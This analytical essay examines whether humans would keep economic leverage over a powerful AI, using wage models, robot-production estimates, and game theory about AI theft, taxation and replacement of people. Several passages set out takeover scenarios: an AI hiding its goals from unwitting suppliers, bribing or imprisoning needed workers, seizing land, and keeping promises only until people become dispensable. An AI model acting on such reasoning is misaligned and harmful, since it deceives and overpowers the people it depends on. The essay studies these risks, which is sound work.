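Economists have built formal models of an economy in which AI can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes four main assumptions: AI can do any work if it has enough computing, the supply of computing grows without limit, markets are competitive, and computing and human labour are the only scarce inputs. Let α be the computing it takes to replicate an hour of a person's work, and A the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. Once AI can do all the work that economic growth depends on, the hourly wage in that work is

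wage = A · α

An employer who hires the person saves α units of computing, each worth A. Some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may be left entirely to people, but it pays less than A · α, since otherwise employers would automate it.

This wage falls if software improves faster at the worker's own job than at other jobs. If better software instead halves the computing needed for every task, α halves, but each unit of computing does twice as much, so A doubles and the wage does not change.

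Restrepo explains that AI ends up doing every essential kind of work, rather than specialising like Ricardo's countries, because a large enough country makes both goods. If Freedonia were a continent and Sylvania a village, the village could not supply all the hot dogs, so Freedonia would make some too. The price of a hot dog would settle at 2.25 buns, the number of buns Freedonia gives up to make one. This is the best price the village could get, but it would stay the same however productive Freedonia became.

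Wages in Restrepo's model likewise level off while output keeps growing with the supply of computing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then account for less than one part in 10^26 of all computing. Almost all income would go to the owners of computing, and Restrepo suggests distributing it through a universal income or treating computing as a public resource. An indifferent AI that owned the computing would have no reason to do either.

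Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy they already work wherever they add the most to output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it. But the proof fails if production needs land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

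In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tasks of differing complexity and model how wages change as AI lets machines do steadily more complex ones. The tasks complement each other, so output suffers if any falls behind. People earn more than machines as long as the tasks that only people can do are enough to keep them busy. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this premium disappears once machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. In one illustration, wages rise until machines can do roughly 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85%. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still require people.

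Their four simulations differ in how quickly the tasks that only people can do run out.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Keep rising |
| Baseline | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink fast, then slowly, and never run out | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

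After the collapse in the baseline scenario, output grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The model's single household still gets richer because it owns all the capital as well as doing all the work. This assumption leaves out the question of who gets the capital income, which matters most to someone who lives on wages.

Smith cites the model and stresses that wages collapse only as far as the return on capital, so people never become obsolete. But in the basic model, that return is also what labour would earn if machines could do no tasks. That wage might not be enough to live on, and the model has no subsistence cost to compare it with.

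Korinek and Suh also add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. If 10% of income goes to that input, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and the premium for human labour disappears after 25. In another extension, AI takes over research as well, and faster technical progress raises wages again. They expect both effects to matter in reality but do not combine them in one model.

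### Below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that technical progress might win for many years but that scarcity will probably win in the end. Barnett uses a standard production function with output Y, technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, where a + b + c = 1

AI workers can replace human ones, so adding AIs increases labour, L. Each worker earns the value of what one more worker would produce. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by t while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by t^(−c).

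Suppose land's share c is 0.1 and t is a million. The wage falls to about a quarter of its old level, and technology four times as productive would make up the loss. But the same million-fold expansion raises the rent on land about 250,000-fold, and better technology raises rents as much as wages, so the wage measured in land still falls by a factor of a million. A worker whose pay once rented a hectare could now rent a patch 10 centimetres square. Feeding a person from that patch would require farming that uses about a million times less land. The hectare's owners would be very rich, and total capital income would also rise about 250,000-fold.

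In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long. People starve or have fewer children, workers become scarce, and wages recover. Barnett points out that this stops working once AIs can do the same jobs. If people die, AIs take their place, and the wage can fall to the cost of running an AI.

Suppose energy is the only scarce input. A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to Yudkowsky. Someone who works eight hours a day needs energy for all 24, so they can pay for it only if a machine would use at least 300 watts to do the same job. The true threshold is much higher, since growing food and heating homes take far more energy than the body uses. A higher energy price would not help, because it would raise the value of the person's work and the cost of their food by the same proportion.

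Barnett guesses, independently of the model, that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The prediction that they will eventually fall that low is better supported than its timing, because it requires only that some essential input stays scarce and that technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years.

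Barnett does not predict mass starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as their wages collapse. They published the essay through their own company, Mechanize, but their reasoning is sound for people who own shares or land and can keep them. People who own neither would need support from governments or charities. None of these models address whether an AI would respect anyone's ownership, which is a question of law and power.

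### Horses and replaceable partners

Horses are the best-known case of workers whose wages fell below the cost of keeping them. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, there were fewer than two million. Clark argues that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding a replacement.

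Smith accepts the example but thinks feed was not the main problem, since calories were becoming cheaper. Horses also took up urban land for their stables and a lot of human time, and people found more profitable uses for both. If he is right, horses fit his own exception, because they lost their jobs when they had to compete for inputs that the new machines' owners also wanted.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with anyone. Their owners decided whether to feed them, and a horse could not refuse the terms and leave. The decline of horses is therefore no counterexample to Ricardo's theorem, but this offers little reassurance to people who depend on an AI for food and cannot leave either.

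Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, and many own land, houses or savings. Learning new jobs would help them much less against a superintelligence, which would be better at those jobs too. Ownership could help a great deal if the AI has to respect it.

The AI researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argue that even if trading with people is profitable, an AI might do better by getting rid of them and trading with something more productive. People do something similar when they clear a forest to build houses. The AI's choice would depend on the replacement return, which is what it would earn by removing the humans and running their resources itself.

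Suppose the people in a valley grow their own food and sell the AI everything else they produce, which is worth 5 units a year to it. Robots using the same land and water would produce 8 units. Even if the people gave their goods away, the AI would get 3 units a year less by leaving them there than by replacing them with robots. Ricardo's theorem does not rule this out, because it compares trading with the people only to having no dealings with them, not to replacing them.

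The argument is weaker if the AI can't yet build the robots, or if removing people costs more than the extra 3 a year is worth. But in a growing AI economy, the return from replacing people would probably keep rising, while the valley's inhabitants can work only a limited number of hours.

### New jobs and human services

Predictions that machines would leave people with nothing to do have been wrong for two centuries, and Smith makes a good case that this is because people keep inventing new kinds of work. Digital media marketing, for example, didn't exist as a job in 1950. Despite the automation in between, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

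Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result is wanted, drafts a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People could do all of this long before the job existed. An AI that can do every basic task can therefore do a new job as soon as somebody thinks of it. The history of automation is strong evidence about machines that can do only some tasks, and it suggests that wages may hold up well until AI can do nearly all of them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, illustrates how mild the effects of partial automation might be. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, AI raises GDP by 32%, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs grow faster than they otherwise would.

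In a hard takeoff, people would also have little time to move into new work. Smith worries about this even if change is slower. He imagines AI taking over medicine and then, ten years later, becoming too valuable in other work to use for medicine, when medical schools would already have declined.

A better reply is that buyers may want a human to do the work. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. But in a simulation where a government limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

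The preference for human workers may also weaken. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. Some people surely would, as some people now pay more for handmade furniture. For others, enough computing might make up for the missing human touch, and then the cost of that computing would again limit a human therapist's wage.

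Demand for human work also has to come from someone who cares whether a human does it. An indifferent AI that needs zinc will not pay extra because a person mined it. People could still sell services to one another, and a hairdresser and a therapist could be each other's customers for years. But both need food, so someone in their trading network must own farmland or have something to sell that the AI wants.

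## What would an AI still need from humans, and for how long?

Grace argues that most of what ants could offer people is work, which people can't get by killing the colony. This challenges the stock reply that people don't trade with ants, which assumes that ants have nothing people want, or nothing they couldn't simply take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for rot or smoke inside a wall, carry glue into a crack, or dig a tunnel for a garden pipe. Farmers have used them against other insects since about 400 AD.

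Ants would work for low wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants could live on 2 kilograms of sugar a day, which costs about $3. Grace guesses that $5 would attract a colony away from foraging. Judging by how long meat ants take to strip a carcass, a colony could carry about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Grace argues that the deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants, which may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could explain a deal to people, and even a very simple deal could benefit both sides. For example, people and ants would both gain if people could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey outside.

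Readers replied that talking is only one of the conditions for trade. The ants would also have to keep their promises and work reliably, and people would have to lack a machine that did the job with fewer resources. Robot vacuums can already clean cafeteria floors. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them robot vacuums. A robot vacuum uses a few cents of electricity a day and doesn't infest the kitchen, so even ants that could speak English would have to work for less than that. If ants did prove useful, people might also breed a kind that ate less and asked for less, instead of giving the existing ants a fair share.

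Grace accepts part of this reply. Ants can do many things that people can't, but an AI may eventually do everything people can, which would make humans less useful to it than ants could be to people. But she points out that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. Humans might keep some niche uses for a while, because the AI can't use a better machine until somebody has built it.

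### The cost of dealing with people

An AI could talk with people, but the conversation would be slow. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a one-hour meeting is equivalent to six weeks for the AI. It can run the conversation with a tiny part of its computing and do other work meanwhile, so the delay matters only when other work has to wait for the answer. If fifty robots stand idle for an hour while a foreman decides what to do, the AI loses fifty robot-hours, however fast it thinks. Anthropic's agents already have a mild form of this problem, since they spend most of their session time waiting for human input.

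Unreliable people could cost an AI more than they earn it. Suppose it earns $100 a day from each person it employs, after paying wages. Over 250 working days, a hundred employees earn it $2.5 million. If one of them deliberately wrecks a machine worth $3 million, the AI would have done better to hire nobody. Resentment makes sabotage more likely. Many people would obey an AI that threatened to kill them unless they moved, but a few might spend years cutting its cables.

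The AI could reduce this risk by watching its workers, which would become cheaper as computing did. It could also choose trades that need little trust. If it bought zinc at the mine gate, it would only have to check the weight and purity, whereas a technician in a chip factory can do expensive damage in a minute. Even so, a person would have to be useful enough to justify the cost of dealing with them, and that requirement matters more as machines improve.

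### What people could sell besides labour

An AI might also pay people for their property, knowledge or permission, or to keep them from causing trouble, but it might find a way to avoid paying.

| What people could offer | Could the AI copy it? | Could it take it? | Could it do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | Yes, by force or fraud | Partly, by building at sea or in space |
| Power stations and factories | Yes, over months or years | Yes, if they survive the seizure and it can run them | Yes, after building its own |
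| Local knowledge | Yes, by watching, recording and experimenting | Only partly, because much of it is hard to put into words | Yes, by redesigning the process |
| Legal permission | No, though it could forge documents | Yes, by threatening or bribing officials | Yes, once nobody can enforce the law |
| Not interfering | No | Yes, by disarming or confining people | Yes, once its defences are good enough |

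Land keeps its value longest, because an AI cannot make more of the Earth's surface and a growing AI economy would push rents up. But an AI could seize land and use it without the owner's cooperation. A technician's knowledge of a machine's quirks is harder to seize, but an AI needs to learn it only once. After that, every copy of the AI has the knowledge and doesn't need to buy it from the technician.

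An offer not to interfere is worth at most what it would cost the AI to protect itself. If villagers can cost the AI 30 units by blocking the road to a mine, but guarding the road costs 10, the AI will pay them no more than 10. It may refuse to pay even that, because paying one village would encourage others to threaten blockades. Grace's bargain with the ants has the same weakness, since a colony that gets honey for leaving the house has a reason to come back.

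Competition between sellers can also leave them with very little. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) proves in a bargaining model that if several identical groups can each supply what an AI depends on, each gets only what it would have had without a deal. If two towns mine zinc, even an AI that can't survive without zinc can tell each town that the other will sell for less. To get a better price, the towns would have to sell jointly, or one of them would have to own the only mine. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable could do very well until the AI was nearly independent, but the rest of humanity would depend on how that group treated them.

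### Who keeps the machines running

Human leverage over AI ultimately comes from the physical equipment AI runs on, which people currently make, power and repair. To tell when this dependence has ended, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, asks in *Self-sufficient AI* whether AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. According to her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, construct buildings for the chips, and build and maintain power stations. All of these jobs currently depend on people.

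In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the AI and robotics journalist Timothy B. Lee stresses how scattered and specific the work AI needs from humans is. If a part needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do whatever its machines can't. Other people climb poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to replace fibre-optic cables. Self-driving vehicles can do some of the transport, but somebody still has to unload and repair them. Thousands of chip workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

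Chips would probably be among the hardest things for an AI to make without human help. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has described a six-stage plan for building a self-sufficient industry on the Moon. It begins with gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, and the industry makes all its own electronics only in the final stage.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. Neither she nor Lee derives this from data, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count the jobs that machines can't yet do. The number matters even while it is far above zero, because an AI that needs fifty million workers has to keep a large part of the world economy functioning, whereas one that needs a thousand could bribe, deceive or imprison them. An AI could therefore take over before it was fully self-sufficient, but it couldn't kill everybody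 before then unless it was willing to shut down soon afterwards.

Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about whether robots are held back by their minds or their bodies. Cotra suspects their minds, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks robot hands, joints and batteries are also far behind the human body, which can work for decades and heals after a cut. He mentions Starship, a company whose delivery robots carried lunches around a university campus six years ago and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots are still uncommon, perhaps because they need too much maintenance to be very profitable.

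In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an intelligent controller can manage with crude hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees can farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers. This is a good answer to doubts about robot hands, which a superintelligence could presumably control very well, but it doesn't answer Lee's point about wear. Motors wear out however intelligent their controller is, though a superintelligence may help to design better ones.

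*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models a much slower transition, in which physical work is automated about 80 years after cognitive work. It assumes that automating physical work takes about ten million times as much computing as automating cognitive work, and that the supply of computing grows by 22% a year. If computing capacity instead doubled every seven months, as it has recently, the gap would be about 14 years. A cleverer AI might also need far less computing to control a robot than the model assumes.

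### How fast robots could build robots

Robot production is growing from very different starting points, as estimates by Denain and Rivière show.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

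The growth of humanoid robots is the least reliable guide to the future, because most buyers want them for research or marketing. If useful humanoids suddenly became possible, manufacturers would first have to build factories. That takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can be faster. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

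Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a small workforce for an AI to recruit, although the count leaves out suppliers' workers. The estimate assumes that ordinary human managers run everything and ignores the help that robots could give in building more robots, so its timeline is probably too slow for a world with a superintelligence.

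The size of the robot workforce also depends on how long each robot lasts. Ten million robots a year with a working life of three years would maintain a workforce of 30 million. If each lasted a week, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any moment. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) combines durability and production in a single number:

P = (r/δ) · e^(K·a)

Here a is the number of robots, r is how many new robots each one builds per year when there are few robots, and δ is the fraction that wears out each year. K measures how much each robot's building rate rises as the number of robots grows. The robot population grows without human help if P is above 1 and shrinks if P is below 1.

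Suppose half the robots wear out each year and each robot builds a quarter of a new one, so r/δ is 0.5. If K is zero, the population dies out once people stop adding to it. If K is 0.1 per thousand robots, P reaches 1 at about 7,000 robots. People would have to build the first 7,000, after which the robots could increase their own numbers. An AI might therefore go from needing a great deal of human help just below that number to needing very little soon after passing it.

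Binder estimates how fast an economy past that point could grow. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each owns. If robots did all the work and the economy used its output to expand, it could double in size about once a year. With construction time included, doubling would take somewhat longer, but still well under two years. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff the new factories.

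The first doubling would take several years, since robots and the machines that make them are now scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of people working in factories would plausibly rise during this boom. Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so an AI that improved production methods could grow faster. He also assumes that the rest of the economy keeps cooperating. An AI at war with its suppliers would start from a much smaller base.

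*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the returns on investment. It estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot able to do a worker's job would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent all the profits on more robots, their number could double in months. The return would fall as robots became common and their work became cheaper, but outside investors might speed up the early growth.

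Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots build robots, and their number doubles in about a year at first. In the third, tiny machines copy themselves within days or weeks. As industry gains experience, the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take one and a half, and the whole series adds up to six years. The total would be two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and ten if it doubled after every five. As with software, physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration.

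Energy could impose one such limit quite early. A reader objected that the essay might underestimate the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered factory. If a panel takes a year to collect the energy needed to make another, the stock of panels can't double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else uses any power. Better panels, nuclear power or fossil fuels would relax this limit. Eight months is still very fast, so the limit is a weak reason to expect humans to keep their leverage for long.

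### The gap after a hard takeoff

A hard takeoff in software could be over before the first new robot factory opened. The AI might then be able to design a perfect chip plant but still need human electricians to connect it to the grid. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, production of humanoid robots grows steadily to 10 million a year, but the total built by the end of 2030 is still under 8 million. If each could work three human shifts a day, they might replace about 20 million workers, but only if they were as capable as people and rarely broke down.

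During this gap the AI could make people far more productive by directing them. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions, so that somebody with no training could repair a machine. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. He doubts people would tolerate such a society and thinks it would need far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions.

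Hiring people would often be the easiest way to get their help. An AI that tells novices exactly what to do can afford to pay them more than an employer who has to train them. It could pay in money or in services, such as medical advice. It could also get people to help without telling them its goals, for example by ordering parts through a company whose staff think they are working for an ordinary customer. Coercing tens of millions of scattered workers is harder, because it requires guards, and an AI without robots would have to recruit those too. Coercion becomes more practical as fewer people are essential.

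Even an indifferent AI would have good reason to pay humans on time and keep its promises to them for as long as it needed their help, so years of fair treatment would be weak evidence of how it would act afterwards.

Companies might shorten the gap by automating most of the chain before the takeoff, because it is profitable. Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical obstacles to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years after the capabilities exist. A superintelligence that arrives later may therefore have less human work left to replace. Lee is less sure that the incentive is strong, because chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and keep their remaining staff to handle unexpected faults.

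The AI could also manage with less, since it doesn't have to supply human consumers or keep every existing data centre open, and better software lets it run more copies on the chips it has. If 10% of its chips fail each year but its software doubles in efficiency annually, its effective computing capacity still grows by 80% a year. It could then survive for years without a working chip factory, though it would still need someone to maintain its power supply.

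An AI might recover chip workers' missing knowledge sooner than Lee fears. Companies could train AI on the work of today's technicians, and a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. It could also redesign machines to suit clumsy robots, for instance by giving them bigger knobs. Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Bacteria show that such machines can exist. Nobody knows how long even a superintelligence would take to design them, though Lee thinks it could take decades.

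A few tasks that are hard to automate could prolong the gap, but their effect is easy to overestimate. Binder calculates that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers, because everyone whose job disappears can move to the remaining tasks. He expects machines to have mastered these tasks by then. His calculation treats workers as interchangeable, so it would be too optimistic if the last tasks need rare skills or are spread over thousands of remote sites. Until the last tasks are automated, the people doing them could ask for high wages. They would all lose this advantage at once if a single general-purpose robot learned all the remaining tasks.

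### Partners in biology

Biology has many partnerships in which one side is far stronger, and some have lasted more than a billion years. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside a larger cell. Mohseni argues that such weak partners survive either because the stronger one still needs them or because it controls their reproduction, in which case they survive on its terms. On this view, the long survival of mitochondria doesn't show that a weak partner can remain secure indefinitely.

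Domestic animals fit this description. Farmers decide which cattle breed, and beekeepers move their hives, take the honey and leave the bees syrup. As in Britain, the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed once engines replaced them. Domestic animals are also a problem for Grace's argument, since people can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, yet they rarely bargain with them and instead breed more obedient ones. She could reply that the communication is still very poor, and that many owners would reward a dog for not eating rubbish if they could explain the offer.

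Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that lost much of its independence early on. Between 1,000 and 3,000 of its genes disappeared or moved into the host cell's nucleus, according to Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*. Some microbes that live where there is little oxygen have shrunken mitochondria that no longer provide energy, but most of these microbes still need them to assemble the iron-sulphur clusters that every cell requires.

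*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, makes the clusters in the main body of the cell instead, using a set of genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria. Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues sequenced its genome and found no trace of a mitochondrion. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found the same in two related species and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago.

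Here a partner disappeared once its last essential function had gone, but such losses are extremely rare. Karnkowska and Hampl know of only two well-documented cases in which cells lost plastids, the group of structures that includes plant chloroplasts. The parasite *Entamoeba* gets neither energy nor iron-sulphur clusters from its shrunken mitochondria, yet it keeps them, probably because they make a compound it needs to form protective cysts. *Paratrimastix*, a relative of *Monocercomonoides*, has the replacement genes but still keeps a reduced mitochondrion, which helps process amino acids.

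A minor job can therefore preserve a partner for a very long time, which gives some support to Lee's view that the last 1% of human work could be hard to replace. But natural selection can only keep or discard changes that happen to occur, and *Monocercomonoides* could lose its mitochondria only after a lucky transfer of genes. An AI could instead list the jobs that people still did for it and work on replacing all of them at the same time.

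## When would taking pay better than trading?

An AI might gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them, even while people still have something useful to sell. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this with an example about hamburgers and cat videos. In the example, a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either one, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

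The person and the AI both gain from trade. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, they spend 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 they would have needed to make the hamburgers themselves. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one, so it would much rather have the person's energy than their videos.

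In the post's example, the person can make 100 videos a day and the world lasts only one day. The AI could make 50,000 videos with the million joules it could steal in that day, so the post concludes that it would attempt the theft even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. At those odds the AI gains one video on average, so the conclusion holds only if the AI loses no more than one video when an attempt fails.

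A failed thief would presumably lose the day's trade as well. A hundred swaps save the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, so theft is worth trying only if it succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts. Punishment raises the required odds much further.

| Punishment for a failed theft, in videos | Chance of success the AI would need |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 500 | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 50% |

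The post is right that an AI would accept worse odds of a successful theft as it became more efficient. If it needed a tenth of the energy for both goods, a day's trade would still be worth 50 videos to it, but it could make 500,000 with the stolen energy. If it faced no punishment, a one in 10,000 chance of success would then be enough to justify taking.

The example leaves out the possibility that people could sell their energy directly to the AI. A hamburger saves the person 10,000 joules and takes the AI 5 to make, so both would gain if the AI sold hamburgers for 9,000 joules each. But someone who eats five hamburgers a day would sell only 45,000 of their million joules, and the AI could still gain the other 955,000 by theft. People would also want other things from the AI, such as medicine and housing, and the more energy they sold in exchange, the less would be left to steal.

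According to the post, countries rarely have a 500-to-1 advantage over their neighbours at everything, and most of a country's value is in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which the invader would have to rebuild. An AI that wanted only energy and metal would lose less than a human invader by destroying a town.

### Punishment and escape

Thompson considers four cases to ask what could deter an AI from stealing. In the first, a government can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys zinc from humans or steals it. If it steals, humans can let the theft go or punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing, or cutting off its internet access. The AI's payoff is S if its theft goes unpunished, E if it trades, and −P if humans punish it, where S > E > −P. Humans lose H if they let the theft go, and C if they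 recover the zinc and punish the AI.

Humans will punish the theft only if C is less than H. The AI can predict this, so it trades if C is less than H and steals if C is more. Suppose humans would lose 8 from a theft (H). If they would lose only 2 by punishing the AI (C), it buys its zinc. If punishing it means switching off computers that run half the country's hospitals, and humans would lose 12, they won't do it, so the AI steals. Thompson points out that societies likewise tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

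The model includes only one theft. A cleverer thief might commit many, each just too small to be worth punishing. The government would then have to punish some thefts at a loss to discourage later ones.

In the second case the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move to a rival's territory. The game now repeats forever. If the AI takes everything, it gets S once. People then leave with part of their mining capacity, and the AI gets a smaller amount, s, in each later period. If it instead takes as much as it can without driving people away, which Thompson calls skimming, it gets T every period.

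Its choice depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. If δ is 0.9, the AI values ten units next period as much as nine units now. Stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1−δ) in total, and skimming is worth T/(1−δ). The AI therefore skims if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them. It works only if people can leave, the rival takes less (perhaps because it needs less zinc), and the AIs don't agree among themselves to take everything. Even then, their leaving hurts the first AI only if people take something valuable with them. Miners can take their skills and some of their tools but not the ore, so an AI with good mining robots might lose little if they left.

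### The stationary bandit

In the third case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson expects even this AI to show restraint, for a reason he takes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson tried to explain why people in 1920s China might prefer a warlord who robbed them continually to bandits who robbed them and left. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed heavily, but he also used his army to suppress roaming bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to them.

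A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. People then stop producing things that bandits can steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, can collect more over time by taking only part of each harvest. He also has a reason to pay for public order, because he gets a share of whatever the society produces. Olson calls this an "encompassing interest" in the society. If the bandit takes a third of all income, a dollar he spends on order pays for itself once it raises total income by three dollars.

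This gives the ruler no reason to be generous, so he raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce what he collects. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, in contrast to a wolf. But a rancher also decides how many cattle to keep, and he may sell the whole herd if the land would earn more under wheat. An AI in the rancher's position could likewise stop keeping people if it had a better use for the resources they need.

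*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats rulers as profit maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. An AI with an insatiable goal might fit Olson's theory better than they did. It probably wouldn't starve the people it taxed for the sake of an ideology, but it would remove them without hesitation if that served its goal better.

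### Why the monopolist taxes

Thompson's monopolist can trade, steal or tax. If it steals everything, people have less reason to dig zinc in future, and perhaps fewer tools, so its income falls from S to s. If it taxes, it leaves people enough to keep them digging, and it collects T every period. The condition for taxing is the same as the condition for skimming.

Suppose seizing everything yields 10 now and 1 in each later period, while taxing yields 4 in every period, starting now. The AI taxes if its discount factor is at least (10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or about 0.67. At that level, both choices are worth 12 in total. At 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and seizing is worth 19, so a patient AI strongly prefers to tax.

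This AI never trades, because Thompson ranks its payoffs S > T > s > E. He assumes that buying zinc (E) is worth less to it than even the little it could take from people it has already robbed (s). People get nothing in return for their taxes. The result is a reason to think that a monopolist AI might keep people alive and working, but it doesn't support the idea that the AI would pay them.

Thompson suggests that the AI might limit itself, for instance by fixing its tax rate or capping its share, so that people would feel safe enough to dig more zinc. If Olson is right, they would still have reason to be wary. An absolute ruler's promises are never completely credible, because no independent judge can enforce them. Olson says history contains no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected property and contracts.

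### When the AI can replace its taxpayers

Thompson's monopolist gets so little after a seizure because only people can dig the zinc. An AI with mining robots would instead get the replacement return, by running the mine without them. The extension below is not in Thompson's paper. It replaces s with the replacement return, R, and leaves everything else the same. The AI now taxes only if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − R)

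The table uses the same numbers as before, with 10 from seizing everything and 4 a period from taxing.

| Replacement return per period (R) | Discount factor needed for the AI to tax |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | None is high enough |

Once R reaches 4, seizing the mine gives the AI 10 immediately and, in every later period, at least as much as it would have collected in taxes, so even an AI that cared as much about the distant future as about today would seize it.

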